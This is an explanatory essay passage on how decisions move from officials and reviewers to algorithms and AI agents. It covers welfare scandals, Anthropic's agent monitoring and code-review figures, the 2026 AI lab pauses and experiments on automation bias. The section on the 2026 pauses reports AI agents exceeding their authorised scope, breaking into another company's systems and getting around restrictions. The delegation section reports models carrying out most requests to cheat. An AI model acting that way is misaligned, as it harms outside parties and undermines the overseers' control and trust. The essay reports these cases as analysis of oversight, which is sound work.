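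Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, according to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026). It held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds that power by law remains responsible. Public bodies must also be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions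 down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The majority found that it lacked jurisdiction to examine the request on the grounds the opposition had chosen, and did not declare the appointment constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out.

Diella has the title of minister but no formal right to decide anything. It apparently has no real authority yet either, unlike the software in the imaginary benefits office.

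Diella could still gain some power without any further appointment. Under the procurement model that Rama presented in November, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. These tasks are part of the evidence and options stages of a decision. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Losing bidders have a strong motive to check, so this could be a better safeguard than an official with a queue of files to approve.

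### Robodebt

The Emirati and Albanian projects are too new to show what happens when an automated system wrongs many people. This has already happened in Australia and the Netherlands with much simpler software, and official inquiries have examined both cases in detail.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare administration used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, covers the scheme from its first proposal to its collapse.

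A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data from employers usually showed only total earnings over a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The person therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the government asks for money back. The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but the people who claim benefits tend to be those who move in and out of work.

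Before the scheme, a compliance officer would investigate a mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under the new process, recipients got a letter and had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or had no payslips, the average counted as proof. Officers had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the automated process started about that many each week.

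Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law, yet the proposal that went to ministers stated that no new legislation was necessary. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the process was producing false debts, but they did not stop it. That same year, a member of the appeals tribunal began ruling that such debts had no legal basis. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Losing an appeal in a higher court could have ended the whole scheme.

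A test case finally forced the government to change the practice. Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that gives people free legal help, sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, a former student. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and, a few days later, conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. It promised refunds the following May. In 2021 the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. Stopping the practice took a little over four years, nearly three of them after the first tribunal ruling against it. The government continued to match tax data against benefit records.

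### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands the software did much less of the work. The tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a model, trained on past applications, to score new ones for the risk of error, and officials checked the highest scorers by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who opened a file saw the score but no explanation for it.

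Most of the damage came later, from a legal rule that people applied. If a parent could not account for part of the costs, or had not paid their full contribution, the tax administration took back the entire allowance for the year, so a gap of a few hundred euros could produce a debt of tens of thousands. Officials also acted against whole groups. In 2014, before examining each family's case, they stopped payments to parents who used a particular childminding agency in Eindhoven.

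Here too, the warnings came early. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven parents, and Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax administration, wrote that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set her memo aside. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the case, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

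The Dutch parents had a human in the loop, at least on paper, but this did little to protect them. Officials used a model's score to decide whom to distrust, and the rule they worked under left hardly any room for leniency. Removing the model would have changed who came under suspicion, but a parent with an incomplete file would still have lost the entire benefit. Robodebt was more directly a failure of automation, since it removed the officer who would have asked the employer. A court case ended Robodebt, whereas Dutch judges contributed to the problem until 2019, and the pressure for change came mainly from the press and parliament.

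### Six American welfare systems

Both scandals involved benefit systems that made recipients bear the consequences of mistakes. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that welfare systems tend to drift in this direction and seldom drift back, a process he calls a ratchet. By "control" he means control over the people who receive help, not algorithmic control over a decision. The main sign of it is who bears the loss from a false alarm. In a system oriented towards control, the recipient loses a payment or faces a penalty, whereas in one oriented towards support, the state bears the loss, for example by helping someone who would have managed without help.

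He examined six state and county systems:

| System | What it does | Movement over time |
|---|---|---|
| New York, unemployment insurance | Detects fraud | An emergency tool of 2020 became permanent |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Detects unemployment fraud | Towards control, then partly back |
| Illinois, Medicaid (public health insurance) | Assigns people to health plans | Towards control |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Scores risk in child welfare cases | None |
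| Washington State | Directs support to young people leaving foster care | Two laws strengthened support |
| Los Angeles County | Finds people at risk of homelessness | None |

He used 52 documents, such as audits, court records and budgets, to rate each system at two or three points in its history, 14 points in all. At each point he rated six things, for a total of 84 ratings: whether the system did what its operators said it was for, how well appeals worked, whether the law tied people's entitlements to it, where in the process humans oversaw it, which results the agency advertised, and who bore the losses from errors. He made all the ratings himself, so nobody knows whether a second researcher would have agreed.

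Dedyaev's main example is Michigan. In 2013 the state began using MiDAS, a system that could automatically declare a claimant a fraudster and demand repayment with a penalty. It accused about 40,000 people. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started this with nine years of litigation to undo it and a $20 million settlement. The contrast is real, but the state stopped the automatic accusations fairly quickly, and most of the delay was in holding it accountable. By his dates, the automatic fraud findings ran from 2013 to 2015. A legal settlement and changes to the law came in 2017, the Michigan Supreme Court recognised in 2022 that victims could seek damages, and a court approved the $20 million in 2024.

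He thinks the ratchet exists because agencies can count the money they save and the violations they detect, but can't easily count a crisis that never happened. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but couldn't document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked for evidence. Britain's Housing Benefit measure has a similar bias. In Los Angeles, by contrast, a research laboratory measures the harm that the programme prevents, so the programme's operators can take credit for helping people. The Los Angeles system also can't punish anyone, and if it makes a mistake, somebody may get help they didn't need.

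Dedyaev therefore limits his claim. He expects the ratchet only where a system can impose sanctions, where people review its output late or not at all, and where the law increasingly ties entitlements to it. Three of the six systems moved towards control, which fits the pattern but is hardly overwhelming, especially since he chose the cases to show different parts of the mechanism. (He also describes MiDAS at one point as a product of the pandemic, seven years after its launch.)

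Washington fits poorly with the stronger version of the ratchet, because its legislature moved the system towards support fairly easily and through the normal process, with laws in 2018 and 2022. Dedyaev counts legislation as outside intervention, so these laws don't contradict his claim that routine management never brings a system back. But democracies ordinarily correct their agencies by passing laws, and treating that as an exception makes reversal look rare almost by definition. In his favour, Washington's laws strengthened a system that was already supportive, and he found no case in which lawmakers easily undid an established system of sanctions. None of Allegheny County's ratings changed over nine years of outside evaluations, a national press investigation and federal scrutiny, which suggests that established systems are hard to move in either direction.

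### Cancelled systems and the missing rate of reversal

Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). The systems were used in areas such as fraud detection, child welfare and policing. Many were stopped for more than one reason. Some agencies concluded that a tool didn't work well enough, some lost in court or feared that they would, and others gave in to pressure after journalists or campaigners exposed errors, bias or intrusions on privacy.

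Cancellations over poor performance matter most for the ratchet, because an agency that drops a tool for predicting badly has reversed course through an ordinary management decision. Dedyaev found no reversals of this kind in his six cases. The two findings are compatible if agencies readily drop tools they have just begun to try but keep those that have become part of their budgets and procedures. Some of the 61 systems were still pilots. A fair test would compare systems of the same age, which neither study does.

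The two studies also cannot be combined to estimate how often governments reverse their use of algorithms. Scandals overrepresent systems that did serious harm and resisted correction, while a collection of cancellations omits similar systems that stayed in place. Nobody knows how many systems of the kinds in the Cardiff report governments have run. The 61 cancellations would be one in ten if the total were 610, but one in a hundred if it were 6,100.

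Governments are reporting more systems, and they have cancelled far fewer than they have added. It is much less clear whether this is reducing people's control over decisions, because most register entries contain no information about that control. The scandals support a narrower conclusion, that a system whose errors harm people with little money and little legal help can run for years after someone inside the government has explained in writing why it is wrong.

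The American inventory could eventually provide the missing rate at which agencies drop systems. Brookings notes that some agencies give their entries no permanent identifier, and OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left identifiers out, so researchers cannot reliably follow a system from one year to the next. With identifiers, a researcher in 2035 could count how many of the 3,611 uses reported for 2025 had been dropped, and find out who made the agencies drop them.

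## Authority inside organisations that run AI agents

Government registers count programs but seldom record who decides. Companies that run AI agents can more easily find out, because their software logs each step. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code. Nearly half of the actions the paper counted were in software engineering, so the best records come from software teams. A change to a company's code matters far less than a benefit ruling, but the stages are similar, in that someone sets a goal, software drafts a solution and someone approves it.

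### Research at Anthropic

Anthropic uses Claude to help develop Claude's successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development. The figure is for August, and it was under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Either way, nearly all the growth took about half a year.)

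The term "leads" comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that divided an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with no human involved. Anthropic put over 90% of the work at the "collaborates" or "leads" levels, and none at level 5.

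At Level 4, people still set the goal and give final approval. Whether Anthropic's supervisors have real authority depends on how closely they check the agents' work. The index doesn't measure that, but the company's monitoring figures give some idea. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Employees also direct and check their own agents, so 50 is not the total number of cases that people saw. Beyond those employees' own checks, software did almost all of the checking.

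The 26% figure is uncertain because, as Anthropic notes, its own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

METR then studied Anthropic with inside access from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before and found that researchers used them mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The second finding is compatible with the index, which still puts nearly three-quarters of the work below "leads". However, Anthropic could censor the report, and METR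 acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR thought best supported its conclusions.

Agents' working hours at Anthropic passed those of its human staff in March 2026, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The agents still depend on people, who therefore keep some authority over the work, but the waiting also gives the company a strong reason to ask for human input less often.

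### Approving steps and interrupting them

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. When Anthropic studied its use in late 2025 and early 2026, the default setting required the user to approve each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

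Fewer approvals therefore need not mean less oversight. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens. If they let the agent run instead, they have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and intervening, which seems plausible.

This doesn't show that experienced users oversee the agent equally well, because users can interrupt only over what they notice. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Some of the difference may also come from who the users are. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared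 in February was averaging about five a day. These people may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start.

The same study found less human involvement in harder work. Among actions that other companies' software requested from Claude, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. People are therefore least likely to check individual steps where an error would be hardest to spot, though Anthropic judged only 0.8% of all actions to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications too, and people may have reviewed the actions at a later stage that Anthropic couldn't see.

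Anthropic has since changed the default on several of its plans so that Claude works for longer stretches without asking permission (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Part of the company's argument is that users approved 97% of permission requests, which suggests that approval had become a habit. The rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were fine, just as a judge who sentences within the guidelines may simply agree with them. Anthropic adds that the automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, though it ran those tests on its own product. Users can still choose to approve steps themselves, but they now have to change a setting to do what used to be the default. The House apportionment formula shows how long a default can last when nobody has much reason to change it.

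### Code review when output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

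AI does not explain all of the increase. The study's main estimate, which compares developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

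Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and receives 20 changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. If 40 changes arrive and the hours stay the same, she can spend 15 minutes on each, or 30 minutes on half of them and none on the rest. The company did some of both. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so each reviewer looked at about

$$\frac{3.1}{1.5}\times\frac{0.68}{0.89}\approx 1.6$$

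times as many changes as before. If reviewers' hours didn't change (the study did not measure them), 30 minutes per change became 19. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which would leave a little over a third of the former time for each line.

The remaining human reviews were less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has real authority only over the cases she studies. If reviewers studied only the pull requests they commented on, the share over which they had real authority would have fallen by almost half. That overstates the loss, because a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, and the developer who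 instructed the AI may have checked it already.

Quality did not visibly suffer: the share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because the merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are and undiscovered errors don't lead to reversals. A company whose measures of quality hold steady has little reason to give the reviewing back to people, whereas binding sentencing guidelines ended because many defendants had a strong reason to challenge them.

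Reviewers at this company were no more lenient with AI-authored changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. They seem to have paid less attention to all changes, whether or not AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar across 224 organisations, where human comments per thousand lines of code fell for changes with and without traceable AI use. Changes with traceable AI use were also less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written pull requests it studied in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may read changes without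 leaving a record.

Anthropic's code volumes are far larger. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that it added more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions in September. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 22 and a half hours a day to keep up at the same pace. Human review had become the constraint at Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the filing lists code review among Claude's current jobs.

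### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the two leading AI companies withdrew some of this freedom. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their authorised scope and broke into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then worked through the remaining workloads one at a time.

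On 7 August OpenAI also slowed work on a new model, Astra, until suitable safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It was worried about how good Astra might be at hacking, although the model had no part in the July incident. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements. When it began releasing Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

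Anthropic's agents had exceeded their scope as well. In mid-August, Anthropic still held that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 31 August it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got around its restrictions. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the next version of Astra, planned for release in October.

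The pauses were real reversals, and they came quickly. OpenAI stopped its riskiest runs at once and at its own expense, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. But people did not go back to doing the agents' work. Both companies mostly restarted, or planned to restart, under tighter limits, and OpenAI's new rules consist largely of more monitoring, better isolation and fewer weaknesses for a model to exploit. American regulators responded similarly to the 2010 crash. Delegation also continued throughout. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research dates from August, the month of the pauses, and Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it expected Claude to contribute substantially more to AI development.

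### From a company to a state or a market

OpenAI could stop its agents because it owned or controlled the computers, employed the people who ran them and needed nobody else's consent. Nobody has that authority over a whole market, and a firm that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. In mid-August, while both were preparing to sell shares, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether a pause was necessary. Anthropic has called for a verifiable worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, which suggests it doesn't think each company's ability to stop its own systems is enough.

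A government can legally switch off its own systems, but people may depend on them daily. OpenAI's pause delayed future models, and its customers could keep using existing ones. A government that suspended its benefits software would have to find officials who could assess claims by hand, or leave claimants without money. The victims differ too. Hugging Face had engineers who could detect a break-in, and it could complain publicly and be heard, while people with false Robodebt bills struggled for years to get anyone to act.

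The company case may be too pessimistic a guide to governments in one respect. Courts and voters can force a government to abandon a system that its ministers want to keep, but an AI company's staff and customers have no comparable power over its executives.

AI companies still employ many people who wrote code by hand until a year or two ago and could take back much of the work if they had to. Federal judges were in a similar position after *Booker*. This ability may not last, since the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has dropped from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today. Programmers who start now will also mostly learn to direct and check agents.

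## Experiments on people who supervise algorithms or delegate to them

People who mainly check an agent's work have real authority over it only if they notice its mistakes. Company records are poor evidence of how often they do, because nobody knows how many mistakes the reviewers missed. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers and can randomly assign who gets a machine's help. But most participants are doing a small task for a few dollars, and nobody's benefits or freedom depend on what they decide.

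### Handing over a decision

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

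In 2018, the same researchers found that far more people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the rules allowed only small adjustments. This should worry anyone who relies on a right to adjust as a safeguard, because a formal right to make small changes was enough to get people to give up most of their actual control.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The researchers measured how far the advice moved each person:

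$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}.$$

All participants received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, they moved their estimates about 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would end up at about 159 in the first case and 156 in the second. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than the public did, which made their estimates less accurate.

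These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were mostly comparing its judgment with other people's. Their preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Both papers predate chatbots, so they are now mainly historical evidence about what makes people reluctant to rely on algorithms.

More recent experiments still find that many people are reluctant to delegate. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, let about 600 people choose between reporting a series of die rolls themselves and having a machine do it. About half delegated. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when they could give the machine vague instructions, but the type of instruction made no difference. In their later experiments, where people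 did such tasks themselves and also delegated them, 74% would rather do the work themselves next time. However, reporting ten die rolls takes so little effort that delegating it saves almost nothing. Programmers who save hours by delegating behave differently, as the growing use of automatic approval in Claude Code shows.

Few of these experiments involve a decision that binds a group. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), comes close. Members of a group paid into a common fund over several rounds, and if the fund missed its target, everyone risked losing the money they had kept. Groups reached the target more often when members delegated their payments to artificial agents, although participants expected the agents to contribute less than people. An agent follows its programme even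 where a person might stop contributing after seeing others hold back. Delegation can thus help a group do what its members already want, which is the main reason to hand over control willingly.

Software may increasingly decide whom to trust with a task. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapted Dietvorst's design for language models. It showed each model ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked the model to bet $100 on the better forecaster. The models' biases were inconsistent, so a firm that lets an AI agent assign work can't assume that each task will go to whoever does it best.

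### Catching the machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), where 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

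Officials don't always trust algorithms more than they trust people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier of algorithms. People may also have deferred too much to both algorithms and experts, which this comparison would not reveal.

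Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied risk scores like those American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online workers estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again. Workers who saw the score still predicted worse than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Seeing the score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

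In a larger experiment two years later, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make the decisions as well as the predictions. The score made participants in the court task more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a second task, about government loans for home improvements, the score made people more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. The score changed how people weighed risk against a defendant's freedom or a family's need for a loan, although it is only supposed to supply evidence. In terms of the stages of a Housing Benefit decision, a tool that officials brought in for the choice of evidence also influenced the goal.

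These participants were members of the public, and judges might do better. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the court saw a risk score (*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*). The score did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made those decisions worse.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people chose among options, and the combination did better in tasks that involved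 creating something, such as a text.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to judge better when to overrule the AI.

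Some simple arithmetic shows why overruling gets harder as systems improve. Suppose a system gives the right answer in a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer overturns its right answers with probability $a$ and its wrong ones with probability $b$. Together they are right in a share

$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b$$

of cases. This exceeds $p$ only if

$$\frac{b}{a}>\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With a system that is right 73% of the time, a reviewer has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. At 95% the ratio is 19, and at 99% it is 99. A benefits officer checking a very accurate system would therefore make it less accurate unless she almost never overturned a correct award. A reviewer may still be worth having to catch disastrous errors, since one of these may matter more than a hundred trivial ones. But an organisation that judges human approval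 of every case by average accuracy will find the practice harder to defend as the software improves.

Newer work with better-controlled roles supports the idea that the benefit depends on the person. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who perform colonoscopies. Software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres from 31.9% to 39.5%. Among experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

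In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded from the evidence on oversight that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they let a government adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

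Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, agree that current rules assume people can oversee AI, but they want schools and professional training to develop that ability. They offer no data on whether this would work. Training might well help with automation bias, but it can't give more time to an officer with 150 files in her queue, and she still wouldn't know which of a very accurate system's answers are wrong. Green's proposal deals with those problems better, although it assumes that the agency's own reviewers and the public can judge the evidence.

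### Delegation and dishonesty

A person who delegates may also start to want different things, or at least ask for things they would not do themselves. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always claimed a six would earn 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule stating what to report for each number. Others chose which of three sets of examples to train it on: one with honest reports, one with some dishonest reports, and one in which every report was a six. The rest turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study repeated this but let people choose whether to delegate, and the results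 were almost the same.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

The explanation Köbis and colleagues offer is that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. But their choices were not random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that more than 84% of people in this condition cheated, and that between a third and a half of those cheaters chose maximum profit. That is at least 28% of everyone with a dial,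 twice what chance would give. The result also held when the researchers changed the labels and when they analyzed the reported rolls themselves. The effect is therefore probably real, but some of the gap between the dial and the other methods may come from how the researchers defined honesty.

Written instructions, the usual way to direct current AI, produced less cheating than the dial. About a quarter of the instructions that 390 people wrote for the die task asked for some dishonesty, and people did not clearly ask for more dishonesty from machines than from other people. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The difference is small, but Köbis and colleagues note that two percentage points would matter a great deal to a tax authority.

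The agents differed much more than the instructions did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, human agents in the die task carried out 42% of requests for full cheating, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, carried out 93%. In the tax task the rates were 26% and 61%. Human agents who refused gave up a bonus for complying. Three other models complied at rates broadly similar to GPT-4's. Of the warnings tested, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's instructions, worked best. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. An organisation can hardly write a separate ban for every way its software might cheat, and a manager who wants it to cheat has no reason to write one.

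All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. The human side of the result has less reason to date. It bears directly on oversight by setting goals and reviewing totals, which can give managers more real authority than approving every file. In these experiments, setting a goal was also the form of instruction under which people behaved worst. A minister who told staff to overlook tenants who are owed money would be giving an order that someone could leak or refuse. If she chose a measure of success that counts only reductions, software could produce much the same result without anyone having given the order. (DWP had a practical reason for its measure, and nothing suggests that it meant to cheat anybody.)

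Disobedience by human staff also has limits. Colleen Taylor's warnings did not stop Robodebt, and Sandra Palmen's superiors set her memo aside. But both left a written record that investigators could use later, which an agent that simply complied would not have done.

### Keeping the skill to check

The most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting bad suggestions. If regular use of AI weakens the skills that come with such experience, reviewers will become worse at the job that supposedly keeps them in control.

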